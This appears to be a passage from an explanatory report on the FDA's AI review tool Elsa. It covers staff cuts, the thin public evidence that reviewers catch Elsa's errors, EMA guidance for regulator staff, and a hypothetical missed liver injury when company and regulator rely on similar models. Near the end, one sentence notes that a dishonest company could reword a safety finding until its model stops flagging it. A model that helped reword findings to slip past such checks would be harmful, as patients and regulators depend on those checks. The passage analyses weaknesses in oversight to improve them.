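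The FDA also met nearly all its review deadlines for the 53 new drugs it approved in 2025, despite losing thousands of staff, according to an analysis described in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. AI may have helped, but the analysis can't separate its effect from that of longer working hours or of reviews that were nearly finished when staff left. Meeting deadlines also doesn't show that the reviews were thorough, since a review can finish on time and miss a side effect.

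### What is known about checking

The FDA says that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" in Elsa. In April 2026, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI to speed up drug approvals, according to Hogan Lovells. Both statements could be true if most reviewers use AI for small tasks. Makary said in 2025 that most staff used Elsa to organise work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings. Kennedy's figure counts reviewers who use AI, so it doesn't show how many rely on its output to settle a question.

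The FDA's statement is hard to take literally now that Elsa can search HALO. To verify that a search had found every relevant document, a reviewer would have to repeat the search by other means and would lose much of the time saved. The FDA probably means a lighter check but has not said what that check involves. "Output implementation" could simply mean that a person decides what to do with the answer.

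In 2025 Walsh described some parts of the process: citations, training, pop-up reminders and the several layers of people who read a document before the FDA issues it. Those readers can catch omissions only if at least one of them checks the document against the submission.

In 2026, officials added that Elsa's connections to agency data leave an audit trail, and that REN Bench automatically tests models' outputs against FDA datasets. Turow reports that they also described checking prompts as part of quality assurance. REN Bench could measure how often a model is wrong, but apparently not how often reviewers notice the errors. The principles the FDA issued with the EMA call for testing people and AI together.

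The FDA does not appear to have published any results from REN Bench or any estimate of the share of Elsa's errors that its reviewers catch. *FDA in Flux* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, called the quality controls on the agency's internal AI "murky". Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who now works on AI at the research company Parexel, told BioPharma Dive in July 2026 that the agency was still not open enough about how it uses AI. She does not believe that staff use Elsa to make final decisions.

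Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, warned that AI does not judge the quality of scientific evidence. It might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering whether the three are better studies. He also said answers can vary from one query to the next. A reviewer could ask the same question several times and look into any differences, but this would not reveal a fact that every answer left out.

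There appears to be no public audit of Elsa by Congress, the health department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The closest is GAO's *FDA* (2026), which covers the FDA's oversight responsibilities and funding up to 2024, before the agency launched Elsa. It reports that even before the 2025 reorganisation, difficulty recruiting, retaining and training staff had led to deficiencies in some of the FDA's oversight.

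An auditor could test the reviewers' checks by removing information from copies of old applications, giving the copies to reviewers who had not worked on those drugs, and comparing how many omissions they found with and without Elsa. This would not put any patient at risk, because the FDA has already decided those applications.

### Who is left to check

The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some in May, according to Athni. Many managers with decades of experience also took early retirement, PharmaVoice reports. They may have been among the people best able to notice that a summary left something out. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

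Staff losses can use up the time that AI saves. Suppose ten reviewers work a combined 400 hours a week and spend half of that time gathering information. If Elsa cuts the gathering from 200 hours to 50, they gain 150 hours, which they could spend checking its output. If three of them then leave, the team loses 120 hours. The other seven can still do all the old work, but they have only 30 hours a week for checking. Reviews would still finish on time, so the agency would seem to be coping well.

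The people who led the AI programme have left too. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, were gone by July 2026, and Fakhouri said it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*), but it still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee in November (Shutt, 2026, *FDA will have to wait for a permanent commissioner*), and Sara Brenner became acting commissioner again (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

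None of this shows that reviewers now check less carefully, but it does matter if something goes wrong. If reviewers in several offices find that Elsa omits dose changes, someone needs the authority to switch off that feature everywhere the same day, and every reviewer needs to know who that person is.

### Europe's rules for regulators' staff

European regulators have published rules for their own staff, which the FDA does not appear to have done. EMA and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies issued *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* in August 2024. According to EMA's *Harnessing AI in medicines regulation*, the principles apply to everyone in the European regulatory network, which includes assessors at national agencies as well as EMA employees.

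An EMA factsheet (2024) tells staff to review a model's output, cross-check it with other sources and consider additional quality control based on the risks. It also tells them to test any code the model writes and to instruct the model to use only the content they provide. This makes made-up content less likely and lets staff know what material the model has used.

Two of the recommendations are weaker. One is to ask the model to check its own answer. This may catch a slip, but a model that left out a liver finding once can easily do so again. The other is to disclose the model's role if it produced most of the final text. An assessor who reads an AI summary of a drug's safety data and then writes her report in her own words would have nothing to disclose, even if the summary determined which side effects she looked into. A record of which sources she checked would show more about her reliance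 on the model than the share of text it wrote.

According to an EMA statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the principles leave many decisions to each agency, which should define permitted uses, train its staff and monitor risks. Less is public about the tools themselves, though Turow mentions an EMA initiative called Regulus. EMA has also considered using a language model to make its guideline on cancer medicines easier to read, according to Citeline's *EMA Explores Using AI Language Models To Refine Oncology Guidance*. This is a sensible first use because experts can compare each new sentence with the old one. EMA does not appear to have published an evaluation of how well its staff catch errors in AI output, so there is no more evidence of effective checking behind Europe's published rules than behind the FDA's assurances.

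### When the company and the regulator both use AI

Companies began testing AI agents for medical writing and regulatory work as the FDA gave agents to its own staff, according to BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier*. One model may therefore draft a document that another later summarises for the regulator. There appears to be no publicly documented case of both models missing the same safety problem, so the example below is hypothetical.

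Participant 0417 went into hospital with liver injury nine days after a dose increase. Suppose nobody had restored that increase to the narrative before the company submitted it. An FDA reviewer asks Elsa whether the trial's liver injuries were related to dose. Elsa summarises the narratives accurately and reports no clear link. The reviewer follows each citation and finds that the narrative supports the summary. Nobody at the FDA has made an obvious mistake, but the dose increase was already missing from all the material she and Elsa had to work from.

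| Check | What it draws on | Would it find the missing dose increase? |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa summarises the narratives | Submitted narratives | No |
| Reviewer follows the citations | The same narratives | No |
| A second AI model checks the summary | The same narratives | No |
| Program lists dose changes before each liver injury | Submitted dosing data | Yes, if the data are complete |
| Inspector compares the data with hospital records | Original records | Yes, even if the submitted data are wrong, but only for the patients the inspector checks |

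The first three checks would fail even if the AI models came from different suppliers, because all three rely on the same narratives. Elsa might find the increase if asked to search the dosing data, but the reviewer would need a reason to ask.

Companies can also weaken the FDA's checks by using AI to review submissions before filing them, as some already do. Suppose a submission contains 100 errors, and the company's model finds 70, which the company corrects. If the FDA then uses a very similar model, it may find almost none of the other 30. An equally effective check whose misses were independent of the company model's would find about 21. The submission is much better after the corrections, but if Elsa flags almost nothing, the reviewer should not conclude that few errors remain. A dishonest company could also reword an awkward safety finding until its model stopped flagging it.

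Preparing submissions for AI to read can also be useful. Hogan Lovells advises sponsors to use consistent terms and make each conclusion traceable to the underlying tables, which would help a human reviewer just as much. A sponsor could also tell the FDA which model drafted the narratives and how often its drafts omitted dose changes, so that the reviewer would know what to check.

The program in the fourth row is probably the best way to break the chain. It runs the same comparison the company could have run on its own drafts, and the FDA could write it once and adapt it to many applications. If it found the increase for participant 0417, the reviewer should reassess whether the drug caused the injury and have the company check its other narratives for the same omission.
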